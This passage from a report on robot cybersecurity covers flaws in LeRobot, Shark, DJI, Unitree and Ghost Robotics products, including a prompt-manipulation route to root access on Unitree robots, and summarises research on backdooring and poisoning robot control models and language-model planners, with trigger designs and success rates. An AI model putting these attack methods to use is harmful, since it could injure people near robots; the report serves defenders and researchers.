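The flaw went unpatched for months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji reported it to the LeRobot team in December 2025. The team acknowledged the risk in January and said this experimental part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, said deployment security had not been a strong focus because people mainly used LeRobot for research and prototyping. Another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, found the flaw independently and published details in April 2026, when it was still unpatched.

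Lobstein points out that Hugging Face had already created a safer format, safetensors, because pickle is dangerous. He also found comments in LeRobot's code instructing a security-checking tool to ignore the problem.

*LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*, the advisory from VulnCheck, the security company that registered the flaw, lists a fix as planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July 2026, but its announcement doesn't mention the flaw. The GCVE record, updated a week later, links to a proposed patch without naming a fixed version. Version 0.6.0 probably contains the fix, but an operator should confirm that the installed code no longer uses pickle on network data.

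Users who need NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 robot model have a reason not to upgrade. Version 0.6.0 replaces it with N1.7, and Hugging Face tells anyone who needs the older model to stay on 0.5.1, the last version listed as vulnerable. These users should avoid the policy server or keep it on a network that nobody else can reach.

According to the security firm SecureLayer7, the proposed patch replaces pickle with safetensors and JSON, a text format for data. Decoding either format does not run code, so the change should stop an attacker from running code this way. It would not by itself authenticate anyone, so an impostor server could still send harmful movements.

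The record shows no sign of real attacks so far. In its April 2026 assessment, CISA noted that a working demonstration exists and that attackers could automate the attack. On 30 September, a statistical model used by GCVE estimated the chance of exploitation within 30 days at just under 1%. That estimate covers the internet in general, so it offers little reassurance to an operator whose policy server shares a network with visitors' laptops.

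### Authenticating both ends

With mutual authentication, the robot and the server each check the other's identity. This would have stopped clients without a valid identity from reaching LeRobot's unsafe decoder, but not a hijacked robot that had one. An operator can add it by placing the policy server behind a VPN or a proxy that requires certificates.

*FogROS G* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) is one extension of FogROS for robots that move between networks. It gives each robot a 256-bit name that stays the same wherever the robot connects. A routing system uses these names to deliver messages and lets only authenticated parties exchange data with a robot. A separate proxy program handles the connection, so the ROS programs do not need to change.

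The next version was also faster than Rosbridge, the common unsecured gateway described earlier. *FogROS2-SGC* (2023) reports a test in which a cloud computer planned how a robot should grasp objects. The network delay through Rosbridge was 9.42 times as long as through the secure connection.

The comparison shows that an operator need not choose an unprotected link for the sake of speed. It does not show that authentication makes a connection faster, because the two systems also move data in different ways, and the delay added by security cannot be separated from the time saved by a better design.

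### Limits on speed and area

Authentication is no help if the real server is compromised, so the robot also needs limits that the server cannot change. A speed limit reduces how far the robot can go before something stops it. If v is its speed, t the time before it starts to brake and a its rate of braking, then

distance travelled = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

A robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second, completes a one-second chunk and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared travels 2.25 metres before it stops. If a local controller interrupts the chunk after 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 0.9 metres. If the robot has no such controller but its speed limit is 0.5 metres per second, it travels just under 0.6 metres. These distances are calculated, not measured, and a heavy load or a wet floor would increase them.

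Lower speed also makes a collision less severe. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to cause severe injury. At 1 metre per second, it has 25 joules.

An area limit keeps the robot inside its permitted zone, even if the plan would take it outside. Like the patrol boundaries, it must rely on the robot's own sensors. Only someone on site should be able to change the area or speed limit. Otherwise, an attacker in the cloud could raise the speed limit before sending a harmful plan.

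These checks are simple enough to run on every movement. Liu and colleagues note that defences on a moving robot have very little time to act. At 50 actions per second, the robot has 20 milliseconds per action, which is plenty of time to compare a speed with a limit but far too little for a large language model to review the plan. The checks still miss harm that stays within the limits, such as an arm gently crushing a box.

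### Running the model on the robot

With a local model, nobody can intercept images on the way to a server or send false movement commands back, and the model keeps working when the internet connection fails. However, robots A, B and C still exchange messages, so a false message from one robot can mislead another's local planner.

Whether a local model is practical depends largely on memory. According to Hugging Face, SmolVLA needs about 2 gigabytes to run, MolmoAct2 about 12, PI0 about 14 and LingBot-VA about 24 to 32. The smallest could fit on a modest onboard computer, but the largest needs a graphics card that would take up space and drain the battery. A smaller model may also be worse at the job.

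The operator then has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Someone who steals robot C may be able to copy them, along with anything the model has memorised from the company's own training data. Encrypting C's storage helps if the key is in a protected chip. The operator also has to install updates on every robot, and a robot that misses one may behave differently from the others. Running the model locally does not protect against weights that someone tampered with before installation.

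With local weights, however, the operator decides when the model changes and can keep a tested version until the new one has passed the same tests. A cloud provider can replace its model on its own schedule, and experiments by Peigné and colleagues suggest that a defence that works on one model may fail on the next.

A policy server inside the building is often a good compromise for models too large to run on the robots. The images stay on site, the delay is short and the operator has only one copy of the weights to protect. The warehouse could then use the cloud only for assignments, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm and the robots can check each order against a fixed list. The on-site server would still need authentication, because a visitor on the warehouse Wi-Fi has a more direct network path to it than to a cloud server.

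## How one flaw reaches many robots

The warehouse has only three robots, but their maker may have sold thousands more with the same software, and a bug in one is usually in all of them. To exploit it across the whole product line, an attacker still has to get past each owner's network and passwords. Three kinds of mistake can remove this obstacle: a credential from one robot that also works on other people's robots, a secret that every robot of a model shares, and a flaw that lets a hijacked robot attack similar robots nearby.

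### One vacuum's certificate

Shark robot vacuums take commands through a cloud service that their maker, SharkNinja, runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each vacuum proves its identity to the service with a digital certificate, much as a robot does under SROS2. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*, a researcher known as tokay0 bought a vacuum, extracted its credentials and found that they also gave access to messages from other customers' vacuums.

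Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that SharkNinja had never restricted the certificate to the vacuum that carried it. Anyone who held it could read traffic from the whole fleet and send commands to other vacuums. A second mistake let an attacker take full control of a vacuum by writing to the record of its state that AWS keeps. Software on the vacuum ran the text in one field of that record as an operating-system command.

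Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service checked which vacuum the certificate belonged to, but not whether that vacuum was allowed to command the others.

The researcher tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought himself, two in total according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). He used the certificate from one to take control of the other, a different model, and watched the live feed from its camera. A Shark vacuum can also hold a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

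The much larger numbers in the headlines come from observation. Over 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one AWS region, and 673,816 of those vacuums (44%) gave a reply associated with the command feature. Tom's Hardware describes this as a reply to a probe. According to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), he took the replies as evidence that those vacuums had the feature but did not test or break into them individually, so the attack might have failed on some of them. But the count leaves out vacuums that were switched off that day and all those in other regions. A certificate works only in its own region, so a worldwide attack would have needed one from each region.

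SharkNinja received the report on 1 March 2026 and fixed the flaw 141 days later, on 20 July, a week after tokay0 published his findings. It changed the permissions in its cloud, which could protect every robot at once without owners having to install anything.

DJI had made a similar mistake with its Romo vacuums. IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us* describes an owner who built an app to steer his vacuum with a video game controller and found that DJI's cloud accepted his vacuum's token for roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. He could see their camera images and floor plans and listen through their microphones. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks.

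Such a mistake can easily go unnoticed, as the DJI case shows, because every vacuum works normally for its own owner. To test a fleet cloud, an operator could register robots A and B to separate accounts and request B's status with A's credentials. The service should reject the request. The operator needs the maker's permission for this test and should use only robots it owns.

### One key for a whole product line

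A new robot needs the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network. On Unitree robots, the owner's phone sends them over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they call UniPwn in this step. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the affected models as the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

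UniPwn combines two mistakes. Unitree had built the same encryption keys into its robots, and Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* reports that these keys had already leaked online. The robots also failed to check the Wi-Fi details they received. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains that an attacker could hide a command in those details that the robot would run with full system rights when its Wi-Fi service restarted. The entry attributes the flaw to firmware that all four models share.

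A shared key changes the cost of an attack. Let k be the time needed to extract a key from a robot and r the time needed to reach and attack one robot over the radio. The total time to attack N robots is

N × (k + r) if every robot has its own key

k + N × r if all the robots share one

Suppose extracting a key takes a week and an attack takes five minutes. Attacking a hundred robots would take almost two years if each had its own key, but only a week and a working day if they all shared one. Once someone has published the shared key, other attackers can skip the week of extraction. A shared key is also hard to replace, because the maker has to update every robot and the phone app without locking out owners who update late.

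The security firm Alias Robotics described the same weakness in its audit of the G1. According to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, the firm found that all G1 units, and other Unitree models, shared one built-in key. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a similar problem outside Bluetooth, in the encryption of firmware updates, that appears to affect every product Unitree was selling in February 2026.

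Giving each robot its own key is no safer than sharing one key if an attacker can calculate them. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station* describes vacuums that communicate with their charging stations over a Wi-Fi network whose password an attacker can easily work out from the serial number. An attacker could use the flaws in the advisory to send the device a malicious update. Ecovacs has listed fixed versions for the affected models.

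### Separate keys from a careless cloud service

By 2026, each Unitree G1 EDU, the edition for research and teaching, had its own Bluetooth key. This should have prevented the kind of mass attack that UniPwn made possible. But Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot.

Olivier Laflamme published this finding on 27 August 2026 as part of an attack he calls UniBLEed. He had already found the DDS flaw in the Go2, which he described in February. The Russian security magazine Xakep sets out the steps. The G1 accepted a first Bluetooth request from any nearby device without pairing. The attacker then got the robot's key from the cloud and used it to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network the attacker controlled. Over that network, another flaw revealed information the attacker needed to exploit a memory error in the robot's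 Bluetooth software. This gave the attacker full control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker.

The cloud service made a mistake much like SharkNinja's. It checked that a user had logged in but not whether the user had any right to the key. In effect, any account holder could use thousands of separate keys.

The other flaw gives an attacker the same full control without Bluetooth or the cloud. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, notes that an attacker can use it through an Ethernet cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. If an operator protects only against the Bluetooth attack, anyone on the robot's network could still take it over.

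Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with hardware revision V1.0 and firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack's severity at 7.7 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.5.2 as affected. Owners with firmware older than 1.4.5 should probably assume that their robots are vulnerable too.

### What the July fix left open

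Unitree added the missing ownership check between 1 July and 6 August 2026, according to a timeline quoted in Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Unitree took about two months to fix the problem after Laflamme reported it, less than half as long as SharkNinja took. Like the Shark fix, this one took effect in the cloud, so it protected even robots whose owners never install updates.

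The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that on 27 August, after the fix, owners could still use their accounts to recover their own robots' keys. To attack a particular robot, an attacker therefore needs access to its owner's account or a key saved before the fix.

This safeguard is weaker for a company with several G1s than for a private owner with one. If the company has registered all its robots to one account, an attacker who steals the password can presumably get every key. Separate accounts would limit the loss but give staff more passwords to look after. Strong login protection matters in both cases.

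When Laflamme published his findings, nobody outside Unitree could confirm which firmware version, if any, contained the repairs. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this. G1 owners should install that version or a later one. Until someone independent has tested the fix, they should also keep strangers off the robot's own network.

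### How an attack could pass between robots

UniPwn's discoverers call their attack wormable, meaning that it can copy itself from one machine to the next without further help from the attacker. A hijacked Unitree robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way, and those robots could then attack others. This doesn't require an internet connection, so an operator cannot stop it by keeping the robots offline.

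Laflamme also turned UniBLEed into a worm of this kind. He tested it on two G1s in the same room, where one hijacked robot could attack the other.

Whether such an attack would keep spreading depends on how many new robots each hijacked robot infects. A simple estimate is

R = n × v × s

where n is the number of robots of the same model that come within range, v is the share of them that are vulnerable and s is the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot succeeds. If R is above 1, the infection can grow. If it is below 1, it will die out.

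Suppose a hijacked robot passes six others, half of them are vulnerable and 80% of attacks succeed. The average number of robots it infects, R, is then 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the number of infected robots would more than double at each step. If the operators have updated 90% of their robots, leaving 10% vulnerable, R falls to 0.48. An outbreak that starts with one robot would then infect about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9 robots on average, including the first. The estimate of R is too high once many of the robots in range are already infected, as they soon would be in a small warehouse.

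A test with two robots can show that the attack passes from one to the other, but not whether R would exceed 1, because the first robot has only one other to infect. It also gives little indication of how quickly the attack would spread through a building, where walls, radio interference and switched-off robots would all slow it down. Security Affairs also describes the attack's reach as uncertain, but notes that it would spread much more easily among dozens of G1s in one warehouse or laboratory.

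Unitree's cloud fix probably did more than any firmware update to prevent an outbreak of UniBLEed. A hijacked robot needs the key of each robot it attacks, and the cloud no longer gives out keys for other people's robots. An attacker could still load a worm with keys collected earlier, or with the keys of one company's fleet. Such a worm could take over the robots in a warehouse, but it would not spread easily from one owner's robots to another's.

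An operator can reduce the number of robots that one flaw reaches by switching off Bluetooth after setup, if the robots allow it, or by using more than one robot model. A mixed fleet is more work to maintain, and its robots may still share software. UniPwn affected two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid because Unitree had reused its firmware across them.

### From a spoken request to full control

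An attacker could take over the first robot in such a chain just by talking to it. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao say in the abstract of a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that they manipulated the AI agent in Unitree's robots with crafted input and then ran code with full system rights. They also report flaws in the robots' Bluetooth, video and long-range radio links.

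This weakens the distinction that Huang and colleagues draw between an outside attacker and an insider. If a conversation can lead to full control of robot A, the visitor becomes an insider with that robot's certificate. The visitor could then use a flaw that spreads by radio to take over robots B and C without persuading their planners. The team's planners would also lose the honest reports that might have exposed the lie.

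Qu, Xu and Xiao also claim that a flaw in the cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. That would be far more serious than a worm that needs Bluetooth range, and the distance between robots would not matter, as in the Shark case.

### Data sent out every five minutes

Alias Robotics' audit also found that the G1 sends data to servers in China, every five minutes according to Ammon News. The audit is not evidence that anyone has misused the data.

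The regular reports create two risks for a fleet operator. If every G1 sends its data to the same servers, someone who breaks into those servers could learn about many buildings at once. The connection could also carry instructions back to the robots. Company firewalls often allow connections that start inside the building, and Shark vacuums received their commands over a connection they had opened themselves.

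Operators can block the traffic at their own firewall, but they first need to find out what else depends on it. A robot that cannot reach its maker's servers may stop working with its phone app or miss the update that repairs the Bluetooth software. One compromise is to open the connection only for planned updates, with the robot away from the rest of the fleet.

### The Vision 60's open control page

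Some flaws exist on every robot of the same product model, but an attacker still has to exploit them one robot at a time. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has published two advisories about such flaws in the Vision 60, Ghost Robotics' four-legged robot, which armed forces and security teams use.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes three flaws affecting version 5.5.0 of the control app. The first (severity score 8.7) let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop. The second (7.7) let an attacker with a modified app join an operator's session unnoticed. The third (8.7) let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

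An attacker has to be close to a particular robot and get onto its network to use these flaws, so they don't expose many robots at once in the way the Shark certificate did. The earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), suggests how getting onto the network could become easier. Researchers found the credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and remote login stored in version 0.27.2 of the app. They were encrypted, but INCIBE says an attacker could still use them to connect to the robot and take full control of it. If Ghost Robotics gave the same app to all its customers, the credentials may have worked on more than one robot, although the advisory doesn't address this.

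Once on the network, an attacker could read all the robot's data, because its ROS 2 software ran without authentication by default. The 2025 advisory also describes a control link with no encryption or authentication. An attacker could copy genuine traffic from this link and then send commands over it from another computer. The link works over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi, so distance may not always protect the robot.

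Neither advisory lists a fix. Ghost Robotics may have given military customers updates without announcing them, and the two advisories cover different versions, so some of the older flaws may have been fixed. Buyers should ask for written confirmation of any fixes. They also need an emergency stop that does not depend on the same network link, since an attacker could block that link when the operator needs it.

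### What a count of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, a group called the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main results, which use data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All products: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
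| Robots: attack possible over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots: serious physical effects possible, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The second row fits the cases above, in which a missing check on a network or cloud service mattered more than anything mechanical. But the figures do not mean that two thirds of robots are open to attack, because the database has one record per flaw. A product with ten known flaws adds ten records, whether its maker has sold 50 units or a million.

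The recorded flaws are not a random sample either. Researchers look for flaws in robots they can get hold of. Laflamme and his colleague paid for their Go2 themselves, which few people could do with a large industrial robot. Researchers may also prefer remote attacks because those attract more attention, so the true share of flaws that an attacker can reach over a network could be well below 65.5%. A maker with many recorded flaws may have weaker products, or it may sell cheaper ones and reward people who report problems.

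The third row counts only confirmed fixes, and some flaws in the other 128 records may have been repaired without public notice. The comparable figure for AI software is 90%. Part of the gap may come from better record-keeping by software projects, which often publish each change. Robots are also harder to update, because someone has to install new firmware on a machine that may be in use or out of reach.

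The security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and researchers from its laboratory organise the community's events, according to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. A company that sells security has an interest in making the problem look serious. This matters most for the 81 flaws with possible physical effects, because the group used its own judgement to classify them. The group stresses that these are not proven attacks.

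### Signs of criminal use

There is little public evidence that criminals have used the flaws described here. INCIBE marks all six Vision 60 flaws as not exploited. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence of attacks on Shark customers. Universal Robots' factory arms had a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that CISA knew of no public exploitation when it was disclosed.

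The closest case to confirmed misuse involves an older Unitree product. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes Unitree's statement that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside cloud service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. If that is accurate, one stolen key gave access to many customers' robots. However, Unitree was defending itself against an accusation, made that day by John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, that it had installed a backdoor on purpose. Unitree did not identify the hackers in the quoted statement and may have meant the researchers who investigated the service. It said its newer robots, including the Go2 and its humanoids, were not affected.

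The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A vacuum's owner has no practical way to tell that a stranger has accessed its camera, and a fleet operator may not keep the connection records needed to tell an attack from a fault. SharkNinja and Unitree run the cloud services, so they are best placed to search for past misuse, but neither has published results from such a search.

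## Tampered models and training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model that robot owners install themselves. Robots from different makers may run the same model, so one altered copy on a public download site can end up in all of them.

Suppose the warehouse buys an arm, run by a VLA, to load crates onto robots A, B and C. Training a VLA from scratch takes a great deal of data. OpenVLA, a popular open model, learned from 970,000 demonstrations on real robots, according to *BadVLA* (2025), a study of attacks on VLAs. The operator will therefore likely start with someone else's model, which was probably trained on other people's data.

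### From a demonstration to the warehouse arm

A demonstration, or episode, is a recording of a robot doing a task, usually while a person guides it. It contains camera images, an instruction, and the robot's joint positions and movements. A laboratory pools episodes from many contributors and trains a base model on them (pretraining). It then uploads the weights to a hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The operator or a contractor downloads the weights and trains the model further on a few hundred episodes from the warehouse (fine-tuning) to adapt it to the operator's own arm and crates.

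| Step | Who can alter the model | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled demonstrations | Any contributor, or whoever maintains the pool | Images, instructions and recorded movements |
| Pretraining | The laboratory, or a company it pays to train the model | The data, the training method and the weights |
| Hub | The account holder, a thief with the account's password, or the hub's staff | Any file offered for download |
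| Fine-tuning | The contractor, or a supplier of extra demonstrations | The final weights |
| Installation | Anyone who controls the arm's computer or the policy server | The copy that the arm runs |

A contributor who can only upload a few episodes has the least power, because the laboratory still decides how to train the model. A contractor who does the fine-tuning can choose both the data and the method. Several of the attacks below require that much control, so their success rates don't apply to such a contributor.

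A downloaded model file can run harmful code on the computer that opens it, or its weights can contain a backdoor. These threats need different defences. A file that is safe to open can still contain a backdoor that makes a robot arm drop a crate on someone.

### Files that run code when they load

Many model files use pickle, the Python format behind the flaw in LeRobot's policy server. Some instructions in a pickle file create simple things such as numbers and lists. Others name a Python function and the values to pass to it, because complicated objects often need a function to build them. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while opening the file, before the model processes any images.

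Code hidden in a model file can run when the file is loaded, giving the attacker whatever access the loading program has. On the edge server, this could include the account key for the cloud model and the private keys that robots use to identify themselves. Testing the model's behaviour after loading is too late, because the code has already run. A loader can block functions outside a short approved list, but this works only if every function on the list is safe and the loader has no flaw that lets code bypass it.

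Hugging Face's safetensors format removes the need for such calls. The file lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. This gives an attacker far fewer options, although the loader could still contain a programming error.

Custom loading code can bring the original problem back. New model designs often need Python code that the standard software lacks, so their makers put it next to the weights on the hub. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user allows it, but users who want the model have little choice. The operator should read the code, keep a copy and load the model on an isolated computer. If the operator instead downloads the newest version every time, the account holder can change the code after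 it has been reviewed.

Tampering with a settings file can make a robot move dangerously. Many VLAs output numbers on a standard scale, and a small file sets how these are converted into physical movements. For example, if the file sets a range of 10 centimetres, an output of 0.5 moves the arm 5 centimetres. If someone changes the range to 20 centimetres, the same output moves the arm 10 centimetres. This attack doesn't require malicious code or altered weights, so an integrity check has to cover every file that comes with the model.

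### How training creates a backdoor

To create a backdoor, an attacker trains a model on two sets of examples. The clean examples show correct behaviour. The poisoned ones contain a trigger, such as a blue mug on the bench, together with the behaviour the attacker wants. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the quantity that training reduces as

total error = average error on clean examples + λ × average error on poisoned examples

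The number λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. Training reduces the error on both the normal and the poisoned examples, so the model learns the normal task and the backdoor together. The finished file has the same format and number of weights as a clean model's, and saving it as safetensors does not remove the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues warn that a model can perform well on ordinary tasks and still be untrustworthy, because attackers train tampered models to preserve that performance.

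### Backdoors in language-model planners

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, tested backdoors in planners that read a scene description and choose an action. For their attack, BALD, they assume that the attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or household robots and publishes it on a model hub, and that users adopt it because it does the job better than a general model.

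The attacks used three kinds of trigger. The first is an unusual word in the prompt. The second is a scene, such as a grey bin at the roadside, which an attacker can set up without access to the running system. The third is a factually correct note in the planner's database that contains the unusual word and has no effect until the planner retrieves it.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 for two driving tests. In HighwayEnv, a simulator, the backdoor caused wrong lane changes. In nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes, it made the planner choose to drive into obstacles. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the published results.

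| Trigger | Test | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy of an honestly fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | HighwayEnv | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Word | nuScenes | 100% | 73.3% | 72.0% |
| Scene | HighwayEnv | 89.8% | 84.0% | 99.7% |
| Scene | nuScenes | 66.7% | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| Stored note | HighwayEnv | 97.3% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Stored note | nuScenes | 35.5% | 72.7% | 74.7% |

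The word trigger worked every time and had almost no effect on normal driving. The scene trigger was less reliable, with success rates from 36% to 100% for individual models, and it lowered accuracy on HighwayEnv by almost 16 percentage points. A buyer might notice that drop if they had a model tuned without tampering for comparison, but they would still see an improvement if they compared it only with the untuned models, which averaged 57.3%.

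The stored note failed on nuScenes mainly because the planner often did not retrieve it. Whenever the planner did retrieve it, the attack succeeded. On HighwayEnv, the note was much easier to match because it described a very specific scene, a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on.

A scene trigger can also activate in scenes that only resemble the intended one. In one test with GPT-3.5, a simple version of the attack caused the harmful behaviour in 96% of these near misses. Adding near-miss examples with correct behaviour, and training the model to reason differently about near misses and real triggers, reduced false activations to 12% but also lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 78%.

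In another test, the backdoored planner made a simulated household robot put a knife on a bed. The word and stored-note triggers worked in every case, and the scene trigger worked in 85% of cases.

Jiao and colleagues assume that an attacker has to break into the running system to insert the trigger word. Inserting it could be much easier in a robot team. A visitor could say the word to robot A, and A's planner might repeat it in a message to B and C. If all three robots run the same backdoored model, one sentence could affect the whole team. A note stored in the shared context could do the same. The study tested single vehicles and robots, so this risk to teams is plausible but unmeasured.

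### Backdoors in models that control movement

*BadVLA* describes an attack on a VLA by someone the robot's owner pays to train it. The attacker first alters the part that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal values from the same picture without it. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean examples only.

The rest of the model therefore never learns to handle the unusual values. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally but drifts off course until it fails. After the first stage, the measured similarity between the internal values for clean and triggered images fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

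The main tests ran OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The study scores an attack as

attack score = (1 − T ÷ T₀) × (C ÷ C₀)

T and C are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger. T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for a clean model. The score cannot exceed 100%. To score well, an attack must make runs with the trigger fail without lowering the success rate of the others.

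The average scores were 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. Normal success fell by at most 5 percentage points. The attack makes the robot fail at its task but does not control what it does instead. A failing arm could still injure someone nearby, although all these runs were in simulation.

### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

The warehouse will fine-tune its model on clean episodes, which might overwrite a backdoor. Results differ on how much this helps. *BadVLA* reports that its attack survived fine-tuning on a different group of LIBERO tasks, with scores between 71.2% and 100% on the new tasks. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack, clean fine-tuning removed much of its effect.

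The INFUSE attack is designed to plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. To develop it, researchers fine-tuned a clean model for several tasks and measured which parts changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its movements. INFUSE puts the backdoor only in the parts that change little, before the user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

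| Test after clean fine-tuning | INFUSE score | BadVLA score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The choice of which parts to backdoor matters. On OpenVLA in simulation, spreading the backdoor through the whole model gave a score of 42.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 10.8% when it was placed only in the parts that change most.

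The result on the real arm is less dramatic than its score suggests, because the clean model succeeded in only about 29% of runs, with or without the blue mug that served as the trigger. The backdoored model succeeded in 28.3% of runs without the mug and 5.3% with it. The mug made failure much more likely, but an operator whose arm already fails seven times in ten would struggle to recognise an attack.

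It's not clear why the two papers disagree about BadVLA. That attack also changes the part that processes images, which Zhou and colleagues found to be stable. The two teams implanted the backdoor using different LIBERO tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method lasted longer. Either way, an operator should not count on fine-tuning to clean a model, because an attacker who expects fine-tuning can plan for it.

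### A few bad demonstrations

The attackers in those studies control the model's training. An attacker who can only contribute demonstrations has a harder task, but experiments on real robot arms suggest that a few bad episodes can stop a robot from working.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained SmolVLA to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square, using a low-cost SO-101 arm. The clean training set had 320 episodes. They made each poisoned episode from an existing one by repeating its first image throughout, adding an invented word to the instruction and replacing every movement with the same fixed joint position. They then trained three models and tested each in 30 runs without the word and 90 with it.

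| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the trigger word | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm locked into the fixed position whenever the word appeared anywhere in the instruction. With one poisoned episode, the arm still moved plausibly but rarely completed the task.

The first row shows that an unfamiliar word confused even the unpoisoned model, so the single bad episode explains only the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, not the whole fall from 50%. The study covers one task, one model and one trigger word, but its cheap hardware and ordinary fine-tuning make it unusually close to what a small workshop might do.

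*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used common industrial objects as triggers. The researchers modified five training episodes, 10% of the training set, so that the robot dropped parts such as a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting them when a trigger was present. On a real xArm 6, the attack succeeded in up to ten of ten runs with a trigger. Without one, the robot still completed all ten runs on some tasks.

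*State Backdoor* (2026) hides the trigger in the data on the robot's joint positions, so a person looking through the camera images would find nothing unusual. Its real-world datasets have 100 episodes per task, and its standard attack poisons 10% of them.

### Why it is harder to choose what the robot does

Making a robot carry out a different task takes more control than making it fail, because the model has to approach, grasp, move and release the wrong object in the right order. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the InfectBot researchers, tested this harder attack with poisoned episodes making up 1% of the data.

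Two earlier attacks, which mix poisoned and clean episodes in ordinary training, achieved the attacker's task in only 8% to 18% of simulated runs, depending on the model. This is apparently because the many clean episodes push the weights in one direction and overwhelm the effect of the few poisoned ones.

The new attack avoids this by controlling the training as well as the data. The attackers first adjust the texture, size and position of a trigger object until it strongly attracts the model's attention. They then train two small sets of extra weights, one on clean episodes and one on poisoned episodes, so that the clean episodes cannot overwrite the backdoor. Finally, they merge both sets into a single model that looks ordinary. This raised the attack's average success rate to 78.2% across four models and four groups of tasks, while the models' normal success rate fell by an average of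 3 to 4 percentage points.

They also report that the attack hijacked whole sequences of movements in trials on a real robot.

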